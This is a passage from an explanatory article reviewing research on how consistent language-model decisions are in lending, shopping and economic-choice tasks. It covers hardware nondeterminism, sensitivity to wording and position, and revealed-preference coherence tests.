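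Each of these configurations gave the same decisions when Zhang and Chu ran it a second time. A bank that tested repeatability on one machine would therefore have measured a flip rate of zero, but moving to another machine would still have changed some applicants' results.

The effect on group statistics was smaller. No configuration Zhang and Chu checked changed the outcome of the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80 percent of the top group's rate suggests discrimination. But Mistral Small 3.2, a second model with 24 billion parameters, selected 54 percent of people in the employment task under the 8-bit configuration and 45 percent under strict 32-bit.

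Strict 32-bit arithmetic cost about 0.004 cents per decision for the small model, which is negligible compared with a 9,000-dollar loss on a bad van loan. It would cost far more for a large model that writes long chains of reasoning. People who use a model through a provider's service usually can't choose or check which arithmetic it uses.

### Fact, heuristic and emotion

Instructions may also make decisions more stable, and they don't require access to the machine. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) tested 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on eight dilemmas from student life, written in Korean and chosen because they have no correct answer. Before choosing an action, the model had to sort the information into facts (given or verifiable), heuristics (inferences and assumptions) and emotions (signals of value or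 priority). In the electrician's file, the late payment would be a fact, "probably careless with money" a heuristic, and the warmth of the grandmother story an emotion.

Lee and Park collected ten answers to each dilemma and used a language-processing program to rate how similar in meaning they were, with a maximum score of 1. In the 12 newer models of the main analysis, average similarity rose from 0.952 without the method to 0.974 with it. To test whether any form would work as well, they also tried one with meaningless labels such as V, W and X. Average similarity with that form was 0.962, a little under half of the gain.

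The headline result is an 82 percent fall in decision flips, from 0.385 to 0.069. A flip here means that a model's second decision differs from its first, so this rate is not the one defined above. The lower figure comes from runs in which the model saw its own earlier analysis before deciding again. Both figures come from models using the method. With no form, the rate was already 0.080, so the improvement over ordinary prompting was about one percentage point. A form that asked for time, place, participant, activity and object raised the rate to 0.419, so a bank that designs its own template could make its model's decisions less consistent.

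A model that can read its previous answer can easily agree with it, but this helps the bank little when the electrician reapplies and the earlier answer is not in the prompt. Lee and Park, one of whom has applied for patents on the method, do not claim that it improves decisions. They also found, perhaps more usefully, that the instability arose mainly while the models were working out what the case contained. When Lee and Park fixed the sorted information and asked only for the action, the models chose the same action almost every time.

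### Making the model repeat itself

Setting the temperature to zero is the simplest remedy, and it removes much of the variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made nearly every output distinct. But researchers still find differences at zero. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports them in repeated data analyses. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a test repeated five times on each of ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one the researchers could set to zero, and its answers matched across runs no more often than those of the other models.

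Some recent models no longer offer a temperature setting, and some others accept one but don't apply it. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, DeepSeek's documentation states that temperature has no effect on its reasoning model. Two runs of that model with the temperature nominally set to zero reached the same correct answer by different derivations.

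Even when setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers identical, it hides how close the decision was, so a risk officer learns more from the approval probability than from a hundred identical answers. Lowering the temperature also does not reliably improve the answers. *LLM4Trust* found no clear relation between temperature and accuracy across models.

Fixed kernels deal with the rounding by adding in the same order whatever the batch. The two most widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on them. A bank using fixed kernels does not need temperature zero, because it can store the seed (the number from which the computer generates its random draws) and replay the draws exactly. Xin and colleagues did this with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

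Speed used to be the main objection to exact repetition. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that took 26 with standard kernels. In November 2026 Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, which added 5.4 to 6.9 percent. A bank that runs its own models can now get exact repetition with little loss of speed.

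These guarantees have gaps. Qin and colleagues tested the built-in modes while varying batch size and how the server splits up a prompt or reuses earlier work. Most configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1, but all of them showed every kind of mismatch with Gemma 3. The tests compared raw scores, so many of the mismatches would not have changed a decision. Qin and colleagues then built a serving program with a mathematical proof of repeatability. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but runs more slowly than the standard settings.

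### Storing answers and taking votes

A bank can get perfect repeatability without changing how the model computes by storing each answer and returning it whenever the identical file comes back. This is useful for audit, but it makes the model's first answer permanent. If the model is right about each file in 90 percent of runs, the bank will keep a wrong answer for about one file in ten. Correcting even a spelling mistake makes the file a new one, so the stored answer no longer applies. The method also doesn't ensure that two electricians with the same finances but different names get the same answer.

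With a majority vote, the bank runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend a version of this for high-stakes decisions but report no test of it. Voting helps least in close cases, which flip most often. If a model approves with probability 0.9, the majority of three independent runs approves with probability 0.972 (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), and the flip rate falls from 18 to 5.4 percent. If the model approves with probability 0.6, three votes lower the flip rate only from 48 to 46 percent, and the bank would need about 100 votes to reach 4 percent.

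Majority voting also reinforces the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. A model that gives the right answer in 40 percent of runs gives it in 35 percent of three-run votes, and adding more runs to the vote lowers accuracy further. When the most common answer is right, voting improves both accuracy and repeatability. None of the other methods in this section is designed to do both.

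### Letting a rule decide

In another approach, the language model reads the documents and fills in a table of facts, and a fixed formula turns the table into a decision. The same table always gives the same decision, and the formula does not take the cheerful letter as an input.

In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026), of the software company Verificate, tested the second half of such a pipeline on student advising. The records of 800 students were converted into lists of 12 numbers. For each list, a small trained program scored five actions, such as a reminder, a call from a tutor or no action, and always chose the one with the highest score. Identical lists therefore had to produce the same choice, and their flip rate was zero.

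The comparison with GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, was more informative. On day 56 of the course, a benchmark rule that Atkinson had written knowing the students' final results recommended no action for 70 percent of them, while GPT-4o recommended action for 73 percent. A prompt warning GPT-4o against intervening too often made it intervene too rarely. The trained programs came close to the benchmark, but unlike GPT-4o, they had learned from examples labelled by the same rule. The result shows that training on the institution's own standard helps, but provides little evidence about whether that standard is good.

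Atkinson took the 12 numbers from a clean database, so the experiment leaves out the step in which a language model reads messy documents. That step can reintroduce inconsistency. Suppose the bank's rule declines anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, and the model reads the electrician's figure correctly as 35 percent in 95 runs out of 100 and as 41 percent in the other five. The decision then has a flip rate of 9.5 percent, even though the rule stays the same. Lee and Park found that instability arises mostly in working out the contents of a case, which suggests that the risk is real.

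The arrangement still has a large advantage for lending, because a loan officer can check "debt payments: 41 percent" against the documents and correct it, which is much harder with an unexplained "decline". A misreading, such as 36 percent instead of 35, also changes the decision only if it crosses a threshold. But the bank gives up some judgment, because a rule with no entry for a hospital stay can't take account of one, even if the file clearly explains that it led to the late payment. If the bank already holds all the relevant facts in a database, it may not need a language model for the decision.

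### Repeatable and wrong

A model that always gives the same decision on an identical file can still be wrong, and it can change its decision when the file is reworded. For example, a program that approves a loan if the file has an even number of characters and rejects it otherwise is perfectly repeatable, but its decisions are unrelated to creditworthiness, and adding one space to the file reverses the decision.

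Real models come close to this. In Zhang and Chu's study, Qwen3-4B repeated every decision on a second run. On the employment task, where the correct answer was yes for 45 percent of people, its answer was yes for fewer than one in 1,000. On hospital readmission, it ranked patients by risk little better than chance.

Outputs that are stable when a prompt is repeated exactly can also vary when the prompt changes slightly. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, altering the prompts at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 24 to 57 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 9 to 27 percent for the small Llama model. These figures measure differences in text, many of which would not change a decision.

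Exact repeatability makes the effect of wording easier to detect. If a deployment always gives the same answer to the same file, and two versions of the electrician's application get different answers, the tester knows that the wording caused the difference without running each version many times. But at temperature zero, the result can exaggerate the effect, because a rewording that lowers the underlying approval probability from 51 to 49 percent reverses the decision, just like one that lowers it from 99 to 1 percent.

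## The same case described differently

The model's decision may change if the electrician's letter opens with the late payment instead of the grandmother, or if a broker rewrites it in smoother English, even though the facts that bear on repayment stay the same. NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarizes a 2025 experiment by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha in which language models' responses varied less than people's when the same scenario was repeated, but often changed more than people's when the scenario was altered slightly. The size of the effect depends on the task, the kind of change and, to a surprising degree, how researchers measure it.

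### Seven games in forty versions

Dong and colleagues, who proved that an aligned model ignores features that don't affect payoffs, tested models on seven games from experimental economics. They prepared 40 descriptions of each game, most of them written by ChatGPT, and kept the rules and payoffs the same. In the dictator game, for example, the model receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The money is a surprise performance bonus in one description and leftover budget from a research project in another.

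The researchers drew the sums at random, inserted them into the descriptions and recorded repeated answers at temperature 1. They then set one description aside, pooled the answers from a sample of the others, and fitted a linear rule that predicts the answer from the sums alone. They fitted a second rule of the same kind to answers under the description they had set aside, and tested both rules on answers under that description that had not been used to fit either rule. The second rule serves as a benchmark because a linear rule may predict a model's answers badly under every description. Comparing the two rules separates that weakness from the effect of changing the description.

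To compare the two rules, Dong and colleagues use the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that two distributions, P and Q, give to each outcome o:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

Suppose a rule fitted on plain loan letters predicts approval for 70 percent of the applicants who write cheerful letters, while a rule fitted on cheerful letters predicts approval for 50 percent of the same applicants. The distance is ½ × (|0.70 − 0.50| + |0.30 − 0.50|) = 0.20. If the bank scores each outcome between 0 and 1, the average scores under the two rules can differ by at most 0.20, whatever scores it picks. In the experiment, each outcome pairs the rule's prediction, sorted into one of up to 20 bins, with the model's actual answer.

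| Game | What the model decides | Possible answers | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which of two gambles to take | 2 | 0.052 |
| Two-by-two game | Which of two moves to make against an opponent | 2 | about 0.20 |
| Beauty contest | A number, aiming at a set multiple of the group's average | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a pot that grows and is shared by four | hundreds or more | 0.464 |
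| Ultimatum | How much to offer a partner, who can refuse and leave both with nothing | 50,001 or more | 0.480 |
| Dictator | How much to give away | hundreds or more | 0.525 |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner, who receives a multiple and may return some | 1,001 or more | 0.525 |

The average over all seven games and four models was 0.349. The models were small or old by the time the results appeared in June 2026: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Their individual averages ranged from 0.308 for Llama-8B to 0.437 for Gemma.

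### What a distance of 0.349 means

The figure of one third is an upper limit on how far any score could change with the wording, not the share of decisions that change. Most scores will change much less. On an ordinary measure of prediction error, the transferred rule was about 3 percent worse than the benchmark when models answered directly and about 1 percent worse when they reasoned first.

The bins help to explain the contrast. In the dictator game, the sums vary so much that few test cases share an answer. The distance is then close to the share of cases in which the two rules' predictions fall into different bins, even if the predictions are only a few dollars apart. A lottery has two possible answers, so many cases share one, and differences in opposite directions cancel out. All four games with hundreds of possible answers or more have distances above 0.46, while the three with few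 answers have distances of about 0.2 or less. Dong and colleagues link the high figures to games that prompt thoughts of fairness and reciprocity. That may be right, but the measure itself probably accounts for part of the gap. It can't account for all of it, because lotteries and two-by-two games both have two possible answers and their distances differ by a factor of four.

A simpler check confirms that wording had some effect. Dong and colleagues measured how much better they could predict a model's answer from both the sums and the description it had read than from the sums alone. When models answered directly, the description explained another 7.6 percentage points of the variation in answers on average, and 18.4 points in the two-by-two games.

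### Does reasoning help?

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. It cut the distance by 80 percent in two-by-two games, where the models' reasoning was mostly about strategy, but raised it by 21 percent in the ultimatum game, where most of the reasoning mentioned fairness. Working through a payoff table is likely to lead a model to the same answer under any story, while reasoning about fairness may lead it to a different answer in each one.

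DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model trained to reason at length, had distances of 0.049 for lotteries, 0.129 for the beauty contest and 0.049 for two-by-two games. These are good results, although small models that were asked to reason did better in two of the three. Dong and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 only in the three games where the other models had the lowest distances, so the results don't show how it would do in the fairness games.

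In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between two gambles and swapped the order of the options. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost the same way in either order, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often changed their choice. The same difference appeared between open-weight models from the same family, such as the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained for mathematics. This suggests that a model's consistency depends more on how it was trained than on who made it.

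Asking for an explanation also changed some choices. With most conversational models, asking for a one-sentence explanation moved choices closer to the highest expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation moved them part of the way back. If a bank adds "explain your decision" to a prompt to help its auditors, it should repeat its tests with the new prompt.

### Gains, losses and a misleading score

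Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models are very sensitive to whether a gamble involves gains or losses, while reasoning models are not. They calculate frame consistency as

1 − (1/|X|) Σ |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p(gain) is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option when the amounts are winnings, p(loss) is the share in which it picks that option when the same amounts are losses, and the average runs over the set X of choices.

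One of their problems is a choice between a gamble with an 80 percent chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500. The gamble's expected amount is 4,000, so a model that follows expected value takes the gamble when the amounts are winnings and the sure amount when they are losses. If p(gain) and p(loss) measure how often the model takes the gamble in each version, they are 1 and 0, and the model scores 1 − |1 − 1| = 1, the maximum.

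A risk-averse model takes the sure amount both times. Both of its shares are 0, so it scores 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, the minimum, even though its attitude to risk does not change. A third model might take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss, a pattern that psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous as a way people depart from standard theory. Its shares are 0 and 1, so it gets a perfect score.

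The formula therefore measures closeness to expected value in one case and gives higher scores for a well-known bias in another. This may partly explain why the 360 people in the study scored better than the conversational models, which surprised the researchers. The two versions also describe different outcomes, winning 5,000 and losing 5,000, whereas a clean framing test has to state one fact in two ways. The results on the order of the options don't have this problem.

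### Names, credentials and phrasing

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used cases much closer to a bank's work. They wrote short case descriptions in ten domains, including lending, insurance and investment, and made two versions of each. Some pairs differed in the person's name, such as James Smith and Jamal Washington. Others differed in the authority behind a statement, such as a famous university or a community college, or in phrasing, such as a 95 percent survival rate or a 5 percent death rate. In February 2026, they tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted how often the decision changed between the two versions.

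In finance, changing the authority flipped 22.6 percent of decisions and changing the phrasing flipped 20.4 percent. In lending, the figures were 3.6 and 3.7 percent, and changing the name flipped no decisions. Pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym flipped about 5 percent of the time, so the lending results are no higher than noise. Each figure comes from about 110 pairs, so the true rate for authority could be anywhere from 16 to 32 percent in finance and as high as 9 percent in lending.

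The contrast doesn't prove that models are safer as lenders than as investment advisers. Close decisions flip most easily, and the finance cases may have been closer. In one, the model must decide whether to buy, hold or sell shares in a fast-growing but expensive company, where many advisers would hesitate. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.1 or less, so a name that lowers an applicant's underlying chance of approval will go unnoticed unless the drop is large enough to change the answer.

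Differences between models were large too. Across all domains, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 1.3 percent of its decisions and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B changed 7.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 6 percent, so a bank can't assume that a good result for one model holds for others from the same company.

As a remedy, Basu and Chakraborty had the model fill in a short form, then applied a fixed rubric to the answers to reach a decision. Their example rubric for lending gives two points for good credit, one for stable employment and one for low debt, and approves anyone with at least two points. The flip rate of Kimi-K2.5 fell from 5.5 percent to zero, and the median reduction across nine models was 49 percent. But GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent, apparently because it filled in the form inconsistently. In education, where decisions had almost never flipped, rephrasing flipped 16.3 percent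 of them under the new method.

The electrician's file shows how this can happen. Suppose the model enters the electrician's employment as stable and the debts, at 35 percent of income, as medium. If it describes the credit record, with its one late payment, as "good", the rubric gives three points, which leads to approval. If it writes "fair", the rubric gives one point, which leads to a refusal. The decision depends on one word, and the tone of the letter can still influence which word the model picks. A form with a field for the number of late payments, rather than an adjective, would leave less room for this.

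### One complaint in 36 styles

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took complaints that American consumers had sent to a federal regulator about banks and other financial firms, and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles. The styles imitated writers of different age, education, social status and place of residence, and Priest told the models to keep every fact. Three systems, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev (a model that returns probabilities instead of text), then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

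In the final test, on 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back, complaints written in the styles of older, better-educated and higher-status people did slightly better, but the share receiving money never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. Even so, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 3.8 percent of the time from GPT-4o-mini, 6.3 percent from GPT-5-mini and about 3 percent from Jev.

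Those rates look small partly because few complaints win money. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6 percent of cases. If two versions of a complaint get different outcomes 3.8 percent of the time, the first wins and the second loses in half of those cases, or 1.9 percent of pairs. A complaint that wins money in one style therefore has about a 22 percent chance (1.9 divided by 8.6) of losing it in another of the 36 styles. The same calculation gives 28 percent for GPT-5-mini.

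Some of this inconsistency has nothing to do with style. When Priest resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini, 2.8 percent of the remedies changed. The writer's apparent social group accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation in Jev's probabilities among versions of a complaint, far less than which of the two models had rewritten it, so an applicant could hardly guess which phrasing would succeed.

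Rewriting can also change facts by accident, which would make the comparison unfair, so Priest used two other models to check the rewrites. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3 percent of them and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7 percent, but the two seldom flagged the same rewrites. Removing every rewrite flagged by either model only reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement from 5.0 to 4.7 percent in the complaints checked. The systems' decisions did change with the facts. Priest had two further versions made of 200 of the complaints, one adding a documented bank error with a financial loss and the other recasting the problem as the customer's own mistake. The average difference between the decisions on these two versions was at least 49 times the largest gap between styles.

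One possible remedy is to have a model rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before the decision. This nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social status, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps, and individual decisions did not become clearly more stable for either model. The rewritten complaint is also a paraphrase, and its wording still changes slightly when the original does.

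### Where a product sits on the page

A model that shops for a user reads pages that someone else has arranged. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, and recorded what Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought. They used these choices to estimate how often each model would pick a product from each position if all eight were identical.

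Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the product in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time. It would pick the same product about five times as often in one of the two middle places of the top row. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Gemini the third and fourth. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data, so it doesn't come from how the models read images. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference moved from the bottom row to the top, so a shop or user that had adapted to the old bias would have had to adapt again.

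Allouah and colleagues express the effect as an equivalent price cut. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row had about the same effect as halving its price, while for Gemini it was equivalent to a cut of about 17 percent.

Later work suggests that position matters far less when the better choice is obvious. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two products identical except for price. For the models that paid close attention to price, first place was worth at most 3.2 percent. In the mock shop the products differed in many ways at once, which leaves more room for position to affect the choice, though the two experiments also used different models and layouts.

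Buecheler and colleagues used the same method to put a price on phrases. They attached a phrase to one of two equivalent products and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so comparing them is a clean test of framing, unlike gambles with gains and losses. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accepted a price 22 percent higher for headphones with the first phrase, or about 29 dollars more on a 130-dollar pair. Llama-3.3-70B accepted no increase. Switching between a percentage and a fraction made no difference to GPT-4o's choices, so a single model can be consistent across some rewordings but not others.

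The method measures how much a bias can cost the user, which flip rates do not. At equal prices, where the choice costs the user nothing, GPT-4o chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95 percent of the time, but raising its price by 1.6 percent was enough to cancel this preference. The product with the keep-or-return phrase was chosen only 72 percent of the time, but that bias could cost the user far more.

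Sellers have a reason to find phrases that sway a shopping agent. Allouah and colleagues asked a model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing features. In three quarters of the trials, the new description had no measurable effect. In the rest, the product gained between 9 and 24 percentage points of market share. Errors that sellers cause this way don't average out over many purchases.

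### Who decides what is irrelevant?

In all these experiments the researchers decided in advance which details should not matter, and some of their decisions are disputable. For example, one of Basu and Chakraborty's finance cases attributes a "strong buy" rating to JP Morgan's top-rated analyst in one version and to a retail investor's blog in the other. They count a model as biased if it switches from "buy" to "hold".

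The switch may have been right. Suppose that half of all comparable shares turn out to be good purchases. The analyst recommends 70 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones, while the blog recommends 60 percent of the good and 55 percent of the bad. The chance that the share is good is then 64 percent after the analyst's recommendation (0.35 / 0.55) and 52 percent after the blog's (0.30 / 0.575). An investor who buys only when this chance is above 60 percent should buy on the analyst's recommendation and hold on the blog's. The switch is an error only if the financial figures in the case already contain everything the analyst knows.

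Basu and Chakraborty compared the explanations that models gave for the two versions and classed 80 percent of the flips as "reasoned" because the explanations differed in substance. But this difference doesn't show whether a model took the source into account sensibly or was swayed by it and produced the explanation afterward.

The dictator game raises a similar doubt. A bonus and a project surplus are the same in money terms, but many people would feel more entitled to keep a bonus they had earned. If the evaluator cares about who deserves the money, its origin is payoff-relevant, and a model that gives away more of the surplus is doing what the evaluator wants. Some of the sensitivity that Dong and colleagues measured in the fairness games may be justified in this way. A product's position on a page can also be informative, since real shops tend to put popular products at the top. That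 could justify a preference for the top row, but hardly GPT-4.1's preference for the first column or Gemini's for the last two.

In a loan file, the paragraph about the grandmother may show that the electrician has worked in the trade since age 16, which makes the income more secure. Records of past loans can show whether such a detail predicts repayment once income, debts and payment history are known, but not whether the bank ought to use it. A name may predict repayment because it reflects a group's poverty, but many countries forbid lenders to treat people differently because of race, regardless of the statistics.

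Some details matter for one purpose and not for another. Priest points out that even if distress in a complaint is irrelevant to whether the bank made an error, it may reveal a vulnerable customer, whom some regulators expect firms to recognize. Rewriting everything in a neutral style removes that signal. He recommends using the standardized text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

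A bank therefore has to sort the features before it tests a model, involving both its credit staff and its lawyers, and record its reasons. If it sorts them after seeing the results, it can explain away any flip by declaring the detail relevant. It should also decide how much weight each relevant detail deserves, because a model can give one far too much. Suppose past loans with letters like the electrician's defaulted 11 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The expected value of the van loan then falls by 110 dollars, from 900 to 790. A risk-neutral bank should still lend, and if the model declines because of the letter, the bank loses the remaining 790 dollars of expected value.

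## Whether a model's choices fit together

A model that ignores every covering letter can still be incoherent. For example, the earlier model's three choices about the electrician's loan formed a cycle, which violates transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each question compares a different pair of options, so repeating or rewording one of them would not reveal the cycle.

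Economists look for such contradictions with a method called revealed preference, which compares what a buyer chose with what else the buyer could have afforded. The tester doesn't need to know the right choice, which helps when that choice is a matter of taste.

### Two shopping trips

Suppose a purchasing model has 10 dollars a day to spend on screws and clips. On Monday a box of screws costs 1 dollar and a box of clips costs 2, and the model buys 2 boxes of screws and 4 of clips. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 boxes of screws and 2 of clips.

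| Bundle (screws, clips) | Cost at Monday's prices (1, 2) | Cost at Tuesday's prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's choice (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday's choice (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |

Each day the model bought more of whichever good was more expensive. On Monday it could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had 2 dollars left for more screws, so its choice reveals a strict preference for Monday's bundle. Its choice on Tuesday reveals the opposite preference. The two choices conflict if its needs were the same on both days and more of each good is better.

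The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such conflicts in chains of any length. Write x_t for the bundle that the buyer chose at prices p_t. If x_s would have cost no more than x_t at those prices, x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s, and several such steps can link two bundles that the buyer never faced together. The axiom says that if a chain leads from x_t to x_s, then

p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s

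In words, the buyer must not have chosen x_s on an occasion when x_t was strictly cheaper.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of such choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function, one that increases with the amount of each good, can account for all of them. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the result holds in both directions. If a model's choices satisfy the axiom, no further test of those choices can show that they are irrational in this sense.

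Afriat's efficiency index is the most common measure of how inconsistent a buyer's choices are, according to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). The tester multiplies every budget by a factor e and looks for the largest e at which the conflicts disappear. At e = 0.9, the purchasing model's budgets shrink to 9 dollars. The bundle it rejected costs 8 dollars, which is still strictly less, so the conflict remains. At e = 0.8, the budget is also 8 dollars and the conflict disappears, so the index is 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets the gap between the index and 1 as wasted money. On this interpretation, the model spends like a buyer with stable tastes who wastes up to 20 percent of the budget, which doesn't mean that a fifth of its decisions are wrong.

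The index can miss a conflict. If Tuesday's bundle had cost exactly 10 dollars on Monday, the choices would still conflict, but the index would be 1 because shrinking the budget even slightly would remove the conflict. Andrews shows that testers can avoid this by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, which makes exact ties practically impossible.

### Making money from a cycle

Suppose an investment agent prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a 1-dollar fee to swap a fund for one it prefers. It holds C. A trader offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up holding C again, having paid 3 dollars in fees. A thousand rounds would cost it 3,000 dollars. Economists call this a money pump.

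A trader who knows the purchasing model's habits can exploit it in a similar way. The trader can buy the bundle of 4 screws and 2 clips on Monday for 8 dollars and sell it to the model on Tuesday for 10. The trader can also buy the other bundle on Tuesday for 8 dollars and sell it to the model for 10 the next time Monday's prices return. The trader makes a profit of 4 dollars on every 20 the model spends.

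A trader can also exploit inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model will sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if a borrower defaults for 10 cents, and a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the borrower repays for 85 cents. The trader can buy both for 95 cents and collect 1 dollar whatever happens. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that language models can be exploited through both their inconsistent probabilities and their cyclic preferences.

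A real trader would find it harder to profit from these swaps. The agent has to accept a whole sequence of offers, and it may refuse if its prompt includes a record of its earlier trades. The trader can charge no more for each swap than the agent will pay, which is little when the options are almost equally good. A cap on daily trades limits the total fees. Loan applicants have even less opportunity, since the electrician applies once and can't take the bank's model through a cycle of swaps.

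Shopping and trading agents are more exposed because thousands of users may rely on the same model. A seller can run cheap experiments on that model to search for cycles in its choices, then use what it finds against every user. The seller may not even need a cycle, because a well-chosen phrase can make a model overpay, as GPT-4o did for headphones.

### High scores in 2023, and what lowered them

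Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods in 25 tasks, each with random prices. They did this in four domains, repeated each set of 25 tasks 100 times, and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. They also tested two other formats, one that stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", and one that offered 11 ready-made divisions instead of a free choice. The table gives the average efficiency index.

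| Goods | People, standard format | GPT-3.5, standard format | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test could detect careless choices, since 99.9 percent of simulated random buyers violated the axiom. In a column also titled *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, Chen and Liu (2025) report that people's scores fell much less than the model's when the format changed.

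GPT-3.5's choices conflicted with each other more in the new formats. Each score compares choices made within a single format, so a switch from one stable pattern to another would not explain the lower scores. With reworded prices, the model tended to give more to whichever person it was more expensive to give money to, the same mistake the purchasing model made. A bank that tests a model's coherence in one format therefore learns little about its coherence in another.

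The near-perfect scores in the standard format are also less impressive than they look, because a program that always spends half its budget on each good would score 1, whatever the goods were. GPT-3.5 responded more to prices than such a program would, but it used almost the same rule in all four domains. When Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to its choices, the weight on one of the two goods was always between 0.50 and 0.51. People put a weight of 0.74 on their own money and 0.26 on the stranger's. Andrews adds that tests with more goods and more budgets would be harder to pass. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), in which telling models to act as an "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially increased violations.

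### Preferences in the output scores

Buchanan and Foster, who showed that a language model's choice of its next word matches McFadden's model of human choice, used the match to measure risk attitudes in 12 models in June 2026. In that model, known to economists as the logit model, the difference between two options' scores fixes the odds of choosing one over the other:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) / τ

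Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the answers "A" and "B" directly for the seven open-weight models, and inferred the odds from repeated answers for the five closed ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then fitted the equation

u_A − u_B = α + κ(Δμ − βΔR)

where Δμ and ΔR are the differences between the portfolios in expected return and average squared return, β is risk aversion as before, κ is how strongly the scores respond to value, and α is a bonus for being listed first. They showed each pair in both orders, which let them separate α from the rest.

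The models handled the economic content well. All 12 gave the higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk. Buchanan and Foster also tested transitivity on sets of three portfolios where the first two choices implied the third. The third choice would have agreed half the time by chance. It agreed in 86 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, at least 95 percent for every other model, and 100 percent for four of them.

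Irrelevant features still affected the scores. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds between the original two, which should have stayed the same. On an index where 1 means no change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.50. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, which would move a 60 percent preference to either 82 or 33 percent. The order in which the portfolios appeared mattered most when the choice was close. Among the open-weight models, position alone determined none of the choices where one portfolio was plainly better, 14 percent of those that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of those between portfolios of about equal value.

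The transitivity figures therefore somewhat overstate consistency, because Buchanan and Foster calculated them after averaging over both orders of the options. An investment adviser usually gives a model the options once, in one order, so the model's choices could contain cycles that the averaging removes.

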